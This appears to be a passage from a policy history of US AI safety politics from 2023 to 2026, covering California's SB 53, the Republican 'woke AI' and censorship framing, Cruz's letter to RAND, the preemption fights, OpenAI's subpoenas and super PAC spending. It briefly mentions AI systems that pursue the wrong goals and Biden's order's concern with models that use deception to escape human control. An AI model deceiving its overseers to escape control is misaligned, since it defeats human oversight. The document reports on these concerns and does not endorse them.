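In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, its shutdown requirement, its yearly audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. New York then passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

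Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety organisations supported SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted further changes. According to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, OpenAI told Newsom that companies should have to follow only federal standards. There was public support for going further than SB 53. In a YouGov survey that summer for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Californians thought the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems, with little difference between the parties.

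The Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor for SB 53. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action remained, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, joined them. Because Wiener had changed both the bill and one of its sponsors, SB 53's success does not show which change persuaded Newsom. But Newsom had objected to SB 1047's contents, and SB 53 was much milder. It still applied only to the largest developers, although he had complained that SB 1047 left out smaller models.

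The attacks on the bill's backers continued. Within three weeks of the signing, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, each suggested that some safety groups were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The law that the safety groups had won by then did not require a licence, an audit or an official's approval.

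## How Republicans recast AI safety as censorship and "woke AI"

Critics of SB 1047 mostly accused its sponsors of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe. In Washington, many Republicans instead called "AI safety" a pretext for controlling what chatbots could say. Matheny, Alstott and other supporters of licensing had been worried about pandemics and stolen models, not speech. But the accusation had some basis, because the Biden administration had used "safety" much more broadly than they did.

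### How "safety" came to cover bias and misinformation

The word "safety" was already ambiguous. Social media companies call the staff who remove threats and hate speech their "trust and safety" teams. AI companies use "safety" to describe both training a chatbot not to explain how to make nerve gas and training it not to write racist jokes. The methods are much the same, so a developer that can train a model not to help with weapons can probably also shape the politics of its answers.

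On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech at the US embassy in London. The speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which she said people often called existential threats. She then suggested that losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was also existential for the patient, and that a flood of AI-made disinformation was "existential for democracy". She argued that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

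Harris chose this definition deliberately. A White House official told reporters that one of the speech's three goals was "Defining AI Safety", and that the definition included bias and misinformation (American Presidency Project, 2023). This was a sensible way to hold a coalition together. AI ethics critics had complained all year that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, and Harris's definition treated those harms as safety problems too.

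The executive order kept safety and civil rights further apart. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists safe and secure AI as the first of eight principles and names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the security risks. Equity and civil rights come under a separate principle, and the definition of a dangerous model does not mention bias. The order also directs agencies to guard against "the chilling of First Amendment rights" caused by the misuse of personal data.

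However, the order defined red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". Developers of the largest models had to report their red-team results, and NIST was to write guidance for the tests. An official could therefore have asked how often a model gave discriminatory answers, though the reporting rules gave nobody the power to make the company change those answers. In July 2024 NIST published voluntary guidance on the risks of generative AI, which listed help with chemical and biological weapons alongside harmful bias and threats to "information integrity", its term for problems such as disinformation.

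Some critics on the left also disliked the broad definition. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, called it smart politics but warned that it might narrow remedies to audits and reporting requirements. Brian Chen was policy director at Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's social effects. He wanted to challenge the surveillance and loss of worker power that, in his view, made AI profitable, and he feared that activists who accepted the word "safety" would end up working on compliance instead.

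### From social media to the Republican platform

Republicans had been accusing the Biden administration since 2021 of pressing social media companies to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board, then abandoned it within months after an outcry. Missouri and Louisiana sued the administration over the pressure, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the Republicans' complaint some support when he told the House Judiciary Committee that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company over Covid posts.

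Donald Trump extended the accusation of censorship to AI within weeks of Biden's executive order. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024).

Two months later, Google's Gemini chatbot illustrated this abstract promise. When users asked for pictures of historical figures, it produced Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, a female pope and American founders who were not white. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February 2024. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense.

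Those pictures showed that a company could build its social views into a product clumsily and without telling anyone. Nobody has produced evidence that the government asked for them, and they had nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe. But for voters who had never heard of red-teaming, they were probably the most vivid example of what AI companies meant by making a model responsible.

In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order in its platform. The party complained that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology", and promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead (Fortune, 2024). Time reported that the promise of repeal worried some AI experts, since the order dealt with national security as well as civil rights. Critics already thought the order was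 too strict and put American dominance over rivals like China at risk (Washington Examiner, 2024). The censorship argument gave Republicans a second reason to oppose an order that many of them already disliked.

*Beyond Safetyism* (American Affairs, 2025), an essay by a conservative who wanted some AI regulation, argues that the hostility went beyond concern about censorship. Many Trump voters, it says, saw fearfulness as the Democrats' great fault, especially during the pandemic, and took Biden's order as more of the same. In its account, warnings of extinction reminded these voters of climate activists demanding a "globalist bureaucracy", and efforts to remove bias from algorithms were probably the most off-putting. If this is right, safety advocates would have struggled with these voters even if Harris had never mentioned disinformation, because warning about bioweapons also means asking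 people to accept restrictions for the sake of caution.

### Cruz's letter to RAND

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest version of the argument on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In a letter to Jason Matheny about RAND's part in drafting Biden's order, which the committee published, Cruz accused the administration of censoring Americans on social media and seeing AI regulation as "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech". He claimed that the same people and organisations had helped with both.

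Cruz supported the charge with 32 footnotes on the pages that set it out, so readers can check most of it piece by piece.

| What Cruz claimed | What he cited | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| The administration ran a censorship campaign on social media | A dissent in the Supreme Court case | Disputed; the majority did not decide the question |
| Harris counted disinformation among AI's "existential threats" | Her remarks to reporters at Bletchley Park | A fair account of her view, but not a proposal to censor anyone |
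| Companies would have to report how well they met NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards" | Two sections of the order | They had to report test results; he cited no NIST standard |
| RAND had ties to OpenAI | Tasha McCauley's post at RAND and her former seat on OpenAI's board | True but weak |
| RAND had ties to Anthropic | Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust | True |
| Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies" | A Politico report on lobbying | False |
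| Open Philanthropy funded RAND and Horizon | Its grant pages, Politico and Horizon's website | True, and Matheny also sat on Horizon's board |
| RAND had helped the administration censor posts | Research contracts and a RAND report | The research was real; he gave no example of a post that RAND had removed |

McCauley's time on OpenAI's board is poor evidence that RAND was helping the company. Cruz described her as an "effective altruism advocate" who had "just left" the board, but she left after voting to dismiss Altman and had since criticised OpenAI in public. Mentioning her did connect RAND to effective altruism and to a famous scandal.

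Cruz also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as funded by AI companies, when its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. He could have accurately cited Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which was a legitimate reason to ask about conflicts of interest. He also described RAND's 2023 grants as money for AI risk, although most of the money was for biosecurity.

His quotation from Harris was accurate but shortened. On 2 November 2023 a reporter asked her about AI and the coming elections. She answered that misinformation and disinformation were among the greatest threats to democracy, and gave Russia's interference in the 2016 election as her example (Harris 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*). When the reporter asked what could be done before the next election, she said only that "we're going to do everything we can". Her answers contained no policy, though they might alarm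 someone who already believed that the administration had censored social media.

Cruz cited Chen's article for Harris's definition of AI risk, but he and Chen objected to that definition for nearly opposite reasons. Cruz thought it gave the government too much control over AI companies, while Chen expected it to produce a bureaucracy that left their business intact. They agreed only that it joined two different agendas. Chen had also criticised the existential risk camp for its money and connections, which could have supported Cruz's attack on RAND's funding, but Cruz used the article only for a quotation.

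Cruz's evidence about RAND and speech was stronger than his evidence about OpenAI. The Department of Homeland Security hired RAND in September 2021 to study which of its missions were vulnerable to false information. In June 2022 it gave RAND another contract, without competition, to plan research on countering such information. RAND suggested in a 2023 report that the government might need to track falsehoods in the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Meta and others were then promoting. Cruz cited a Fox News story about claims by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, to show that contracts like these had led to censorship. He mentioned in his footnotes that the administration froze millions of dollars for this kind of research in 2022.

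The best document in his favour was a RAND paper of April 2024 on generative AI and disinformation. The paper suggested that the government could "set requirements for basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. That would be government regulation of what chatbots say. The paper also warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent. But RAND published it six months after the order, so it is not evidence of what RAND contributed to the order.

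Cruz's evidence for RAND's contribution to the order was Alstott's six recommendations to the Senate, none of which dealt with misinformation or bias. If the order had copied them exactly, it would have tightened controls on weapons research without adding any on speech. Cruz showed no connection between RAND's work on disinformation and its work on dangerous models, except that RAND did both.

Cruz gave Matheny two weeks to answer. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests, including an account of RAND's work on the order, a list of meetings, and every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to "misinformation, malinformation, disinformation, or AI". The request for grants and contracts would have required RAND to list research on stolen model weights alongside research on online rumours.

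Cruz also made arguments besides censorship that year. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials* (2024), he demanded records from four agencies about staff they had hired or borrowed to carry out Biden's order. In the committee's statement *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called AI regulation "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture" and warned that it would drive innovation to China. He had opposed AI regulation since at least September 2023, so the censorship argument did not change his mind. It may have been more useful for persuading other conservatives, who had little interest in start-ups but remembered the pandemic.

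### After the election

On 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's victory, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland for information about foreign influence on American AI policy. He objected to an agreement with Britain to align the two countries' methods of evaluating AI models, and to an AI treaty the Biden administration had signed in September, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he warned that international standards would let "unelected bureaucrats" censor "disfavored code and AI-generated material".

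Cruz also criticised Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had become one of the best-known advocates of action against catastrophic AI risks. He quoted Bengio's phrase "epidemics of automated fake news", though fake news was a small part of what worried Bengio. Bengio, like Harris, had described both fake news and the loss of control over AI as AI risks, which allowed Cruz to treat him as someone who wanted to police the news.

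The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier* on 18 December 2024. They argued that the Biden administration had moved from pressing social media companies to pressing AI developers, chiefly by urging them to prevent biased and harmful output. They also objected to federal grants for software that detects misinformation, and to foreign AI rules. The grants existed, and officials had openly asked companies to reduce bias, but voluntary commitments and NIST guidelines did not let anyone punish a company for what its chatbot said. Republicans could reply that informal pressure had been enough to worry Meta. The committee was still looking for direct evidence in March 2025, when its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI.

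Americans for Prosperity had made a similar argument against licences in May 2023. Cruz and the House staff were now using it against reporting rules, tests and voluntary standards, which would have given officials far less power over chatbots than licences. By then, licensing had already lost most of its support. Jay Obernolte had rejected frontier licences three months before the party platform and five months before the letter to RAND.

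### The argument in office

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement declaring that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Fortune (2025) reported that the new order did not specify which existing policies were holding AI back. The order directed three of Trump's advisers to review all the "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

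Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order cancelled the provisions on civil rights and the reporting requirement for models that might help people build weapons. Reporting required no permission, so someone who objected only to licences would have had no need to cancel it. The requirement's repeal is the clearest case of a weaker safety measure losing support because of what Republicans associated with it. But they associated it with Biden and the left at least as much as with effective altruists, and Trump might have revoked any AI order Biden had signed.

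Vice President JD Vance repeated the argument in February at an international summit in Paris, where he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and promised that American AI would not become a tool for censorship. He reminded his audience of image generators that had shown George Washington as Black, though those images were a private company's mistake and no safety rule had required them. Vance also used the capture argument, suggesting that when a large company asked for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

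In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He also told the centre to examine risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He had dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the work that AI safety advocates cared about most. Similarly, in its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its main guidance on AI risk, but still wanted the government to evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security.

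Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It tells agencies to buy language models only if they are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gives altered pictures of popes and Founding Fathers as an example of what to avoid. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was the witness at a Senate hearing that September (Tech Policy Press, 2025). According to the Space Foundation's summary of the hearing, the order was the administration's "primary lever to shape model behavior".

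The order applies only to software the government buys, and the government is entitled to want that software to be accurate. But companies usually sell versions of the same few models to everyone, and officials now had to judge whether a chatbot's answers were neutral, which is close to the power Cruz had accused the Biden administration of seeking. A Democratic president could keep the rule and apply a different idea of neutrality.

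As chairman of the Commerce Committee from January 2025, Cruz also attacked the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had advised on a Texas AI bill written by fellow Republican Giovanni Capriglione. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* calls the group "woke" and accuses it of supporting laws for "policing speech and embedding DEI principles in AI code" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Cruz objected partly because the original bill required tests and approval before anyone could use certain AI systems, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. This is one of the few cases in which a Republican leader tied the accusation directly to something like a licence.

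### Republicans who still wanted rules

Josh Hawley shared much of his party's anger about censorship. In 2019 he had proposed that the largest social media companies prove their political neutrality to the Federal Trade Commission to keep their legal immunity for what users posted. He distrusted technology companies and so wanted them to answer to a regulator. He continued to support binding rules for frontier AI after Trump returned to office, and introduced a bill with Blumenthal in September 2025.

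In the same month as the House Judiciary report, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran helped introduce a licensing bill that left out bias and misinformation, so the charge of censorship hardly applied to it. Keeping speech out of the bill was not enough to get it passed, though its sponsors had little time left.

Social conservatives wanted different rules. According to an essay in American Affairs, they helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in mid-2025. The essay proposes keeping AI products away from children until the products meet design standards that protect children. It accepts nearly all of the complaint about "safetyism" but still favours regulation, although it treats rogue superintelligence as a problem for later. These conservatives were potential allies for AI safety advocates, but they worried about chatbots flattering lonely teenagers, and a licence for training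 frontier models would not have been an obvious solution to that.

Safety groups responded by talking more about national security. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a strategy with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI. They compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and wrote about deterring rivals, stopping theft and keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Safety advocates had made some of these points for years, so the change was partly in emphasis. The new emphasis suited an administration that was willing to test models for weapons risks as long as the work wasn't described as safety.

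By June 2026 Trump had signed an order that revived some of the kinds of work in Biden's, including government access to powerful models before release, this time on a voluntary basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks. The scope also narrowed, as Trump's order selects models for review by their cyber capabilities alone, while Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included one that could use deception to escape human control.

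## Officials and campaign money against safety groups, 2025 to mid-2026

Before 2025, most attacks on AI safety advocates came from journalists, investors and a few members of Congress. After Trump returned to office, a White House adviser joined in, OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit groups that had criticised it, and a political fund backed by technology investors claimed to have raised more than $100 million. Much of the dispute was over state laws, because Congress had still not passed a general AI law.

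### Two failed attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. When Congress overrides state laws (preemption), it normally sets a national standard to replace them, as it did for food labels in 1990, but this bill set none. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to Adam Thierer, who proposed a moratorium in May 2024, writing for the free-market R Street Institute, while California was considering SB 1047.

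OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had asked the Trump administration to override state laws. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework instead, two years after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Altman still thought some regulation was necessary, but said that a patchwork of state rules would be "a real mess". He also doubted that rules that took years to write could keep up with the technology, which would be a reason to avoid a slow licensing agency no matter who proposed it.

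An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the largest companies wanted it but feared they would look greedy if they asked for it openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to broadband funding. States that accepted any of $500 million in new funds would have had to comply or risk their share of a $42.5 billion programme. Several Republicans objected, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and a group of governors. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". Skynet is the murderous computer in the Terminator films, which critics had used in 2023 to ridicule safety advocates.

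Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety, then abandoned it within a day. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The vote overstates opposition to the ban, because Cruz voted against his own provision once the deal had collapsed. Many opponents also cared little about frontier models. A group of 40 state attorneys general, for example, wanted to protect laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software and automated scam calls. Blackburn said that Congress had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" and that the states had done so. Congress's inaction, which had helped to stop federal licensing, thus became an argument for keeping state laws.

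House majority leader Steve Scalise then tried, with Trump's endorsement, to put preemption into the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the opponents included child-safety groups, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and AI safety advocates.

Bannon and the child-safety groups worked with safety advocates despite the backlash, which suggests it hadn't made the advocates too embarrassing to work with. But the coalition agreed only on what it opposed, so a senator could defend Tennessee's right to ban deepfakes and still vote against requiring a federal licence to train a model.

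### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Marc Andreessen had made much the same accusation against AI companies in 2023, but Sacks was a government official accusing one named company.

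He was replying to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had opposed licensing in 2023. The day before, Clark (2025) had published a speech in *Import AI 431* calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems were starting to help design their successors. But he asked only that the public force companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish what they knew about AI systems that pursued the wrong goals.

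One passage gave Sacks some support. Clark expected a crisis, and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to turn public fear into stricter laws. Clark himself concluded that companies should listen to the public and have policies and disclosure rules ready before the crisis came. His fear may well have been sincere, but it could also have helped Anthropic.

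It is easier to check whether Anthropic's policies would shut out rivals than to check its motives. Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, California's transparency law, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

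The objection that fixed costs shut out small firms is weak in the case of SB 53. A start-up with $100 million in sales pays nothing under the law, and once its sales pass $500 million, publishing a safety protocol should cost it a tiny share of its income. Anthropic might still gain a little from a law that makes competitors do what it already does, but much less than Sacks described.

His claim that Anthropic was the main cause of a "state regulatory frenzy" was even weaker. The advocacy group Public Citizen had counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have displaced, and the ones the attorneys general worried about losing mostly dealt with ordinary consumer protection. Anthropic had supported one prominent bill about frontier models, which could hardly account for the rest.

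Amodei spent much of his statement on where Anthropic agreed with the administration. He cited a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and the company's praise for Trump's AI plan, and quoted JD Vance approvingly. To answer claims that Anthropic's models were politically biased, he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He described the moratorium as a single amendment on which the company "respectfully disagreed". Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

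Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". His venture capital firm had invested in the company, so he was no more neutral than Sacks, who was also a venture capitalist. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described Amodei's trip to Washington in early December to meet administration officials and senators of both parties. Anthropic had evidently lost some goodwill because of the charge and wanted it back, but it had not withdrawn its support for SB 53.

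### OpenAI's subpoenas

Also in October, Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and was now general counsel of Encode, formerly Encode Justice. Encode had three full-time employees and was a sponsor of SB 53. Calvin said that OpenAI had served him while legislators were still debating SB 53, and that he had kept quiet until Governor Newsom signed it.

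OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin replied that Encode had never received funding from Musk or spoken to him.

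Kwon published the nine requests to show that they were really about Musk, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Several fit Kwon's explanation, such as those for records of any part Musk had played in founding Encode, any money he had given it, and any coordination with him or Mark Zuckerberg. But OpenAI also asked Encode to identify all its funders and to hand over all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The last request would have covered Calvin's private messages to California legislators, even those with no mention of Musk.

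Kwon answered that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Lawyers do often start with broad requests, but that does not explain why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure needed an outside group's correspondence about a safety law. Calvin's lawyers objected to the request, and he said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the period for collecting evidence had since closed.

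Tyler Johnston, who ran the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, received similar demands at his home in Oklahoma. He said that his group had no part in the lawsuit, though it had organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring. He interpreted the demands as a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He would have been happy to tell OpenAI that Musk did not fund him.

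OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that objected to OpenAI's handling of charitable assets. OpenAI was therefore pursuing critics of its restructuring in general, only some of which were AI safety groups.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that he agreed Musk was "out to get us" but did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power". Helen Toner, the former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, praised some of OpenAI's safety research but condemned the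 "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but they took up the time of a very small staff during a legislative campaign. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. A group less sure of its legal position might have stopped lobbying.

### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. By spring 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million but claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The difference may be pledges that donors had not yet paid.

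A connected group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. A Wired journalist reported that marketing agencies working for the group offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. One of the agencies had approached her.

The super PAC opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the campaign against him to one by Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, and other politicians learned that they might lose their seats too if they opposed the industry.

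Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir and taken donations from its employees. Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded Palantir. The choice of attack suggests that the organisers did not expect Democratic voters in Manhattan to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

Safety advocates now had election money too. Public First, a nonprofit that supports candidates from both parties through super PACs, set out to raise at least $50 million, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. In Bores's race, the groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

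| Spender | Aim | Amount | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | More than $8 million | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, Perplexity and others |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Elect Bores | More than $13 million | The Public First network |
| You Can Push Back | Elect Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| DREAM NYC | Elect Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety |
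| Michael Bloomberg | Elect Micah Lasher | At least $10 million | His own fortune |

Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly. Anthropic's part is hard to measure. Transformer describes Anthropic's funding of Jobs and Democracy PAC as indirect, and has also reported that Public First's network cannot use Anthropic's donations to influence elections. If so, other donors presumably paid for the advertisements. Public First does not have to name its donors.

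Bores lost on 23 June 2026. With 87 per cent of the votes counted, Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, had 39 per cent and Bores 35 per cent. The Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and was endorsed by both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance when the super PAC entered the race in November 2025, and 31 per cent on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him sympathetic national coverage and more donors, and he might have done worse if Leading the Future had ignored him. The $19 million from safety groups may also have achieved little, since most of it arrived late.

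Voters did not choose an opponent of regulation, either. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them on children, jobs or the environment. The campaign may have worked better as a warning to politicians. A legislator elsewhere without $19 million in support might reasonably decide not to sponsor a frontier AI bill, and nobody would hear about it.

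### What the $5.9 billion counts

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on the donors behind AI safety work. The New York Post covered it in an article that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes and criticises. According to the Post, the report found that a "tight network of donors" around Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The Post presented these sums as evidence that "doomers have been spending a fortune".

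By the Post's own figures, most of the $5.9 billion was not for AI politics. The newspaper says the network gave more than $611 million, about a tenth of the total, to candidates, AI safety organisations and "dark money" groups, which can spend on politics without naming their donors. Much of the rest probably went to Coefficient Giving's other causes, which include malaria prevention, scientific research and better treatment of farm animals.

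Even $611 million is too high a figure for spending on AI policy. It combines donations to candidates, nearly all of them Democrats, with grants to nonprofits. Dustin Moskovitz was a large Democratic donor before AI was an election issue, promising $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. An AI safety organisation may also spend a grant on technical research rather than policy work.

Semafor's 2024 figure of $330 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending is a better guide, and is less than 6 per cent of $5.9 billion. Later grants will have raised the amount, but it included research as well as policy. The $37.8 billion in pledges is an even poorer guide to lobbying, because donors who pledge to give away their fortunes do not commit to spending them on AI.

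The Bull Moose Project shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. The Post asked Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, to comment on the safety advocates' money, but did not tell readers who funded him. None of this makes the sums wrong, and safety advocates do depend heavily on a few very rich people. But the total probably includes money for malaria nets, so readers could not use it to compare the two sides' political spending.

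### From licences to transparency

By 2025 many safety advocates were asking for much less than a licence. SB 53 relied on disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed that June required safety tests and risk assessments. Bores wanted Congress to add mandatory reporting, independent testing, and emergency plans that might include a way to shut AI systems down. None of these proposals would have required a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model.

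Safety advocates still faced attacks when they sought transparency laws instead of licensing. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed one such law, and Leading the Future chose the sponsor of another as its first target. Yet both laws passed, even though critics of safety advocates had more money and better access to government than ever. Licensing had stalled in Congress in 2023, when the attacks were only beginning. This is further evidence that the licensing requirement itself was a greater obstacle than its advocates' reputation. The comparison is imperfect because Democrats controlled both state legislatures and Congress had not passed a transparency law either.

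Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, but its critics kept writing about it under the new name. Some people in the movement thought the problem went beyond the name. In a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent AI safety experts gave "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular" as the field's main mistakes. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image.

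Transformer developed this criticism in spring 2026, arguing that safety advocates had preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigns, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. It said this secrecy made people distrust the advocates and left the public argument to industry lobbyists and populists. Jeff Alstott's private licensing proposal of 2023 is a good example, because it looked like part of a plot once journalists found it.

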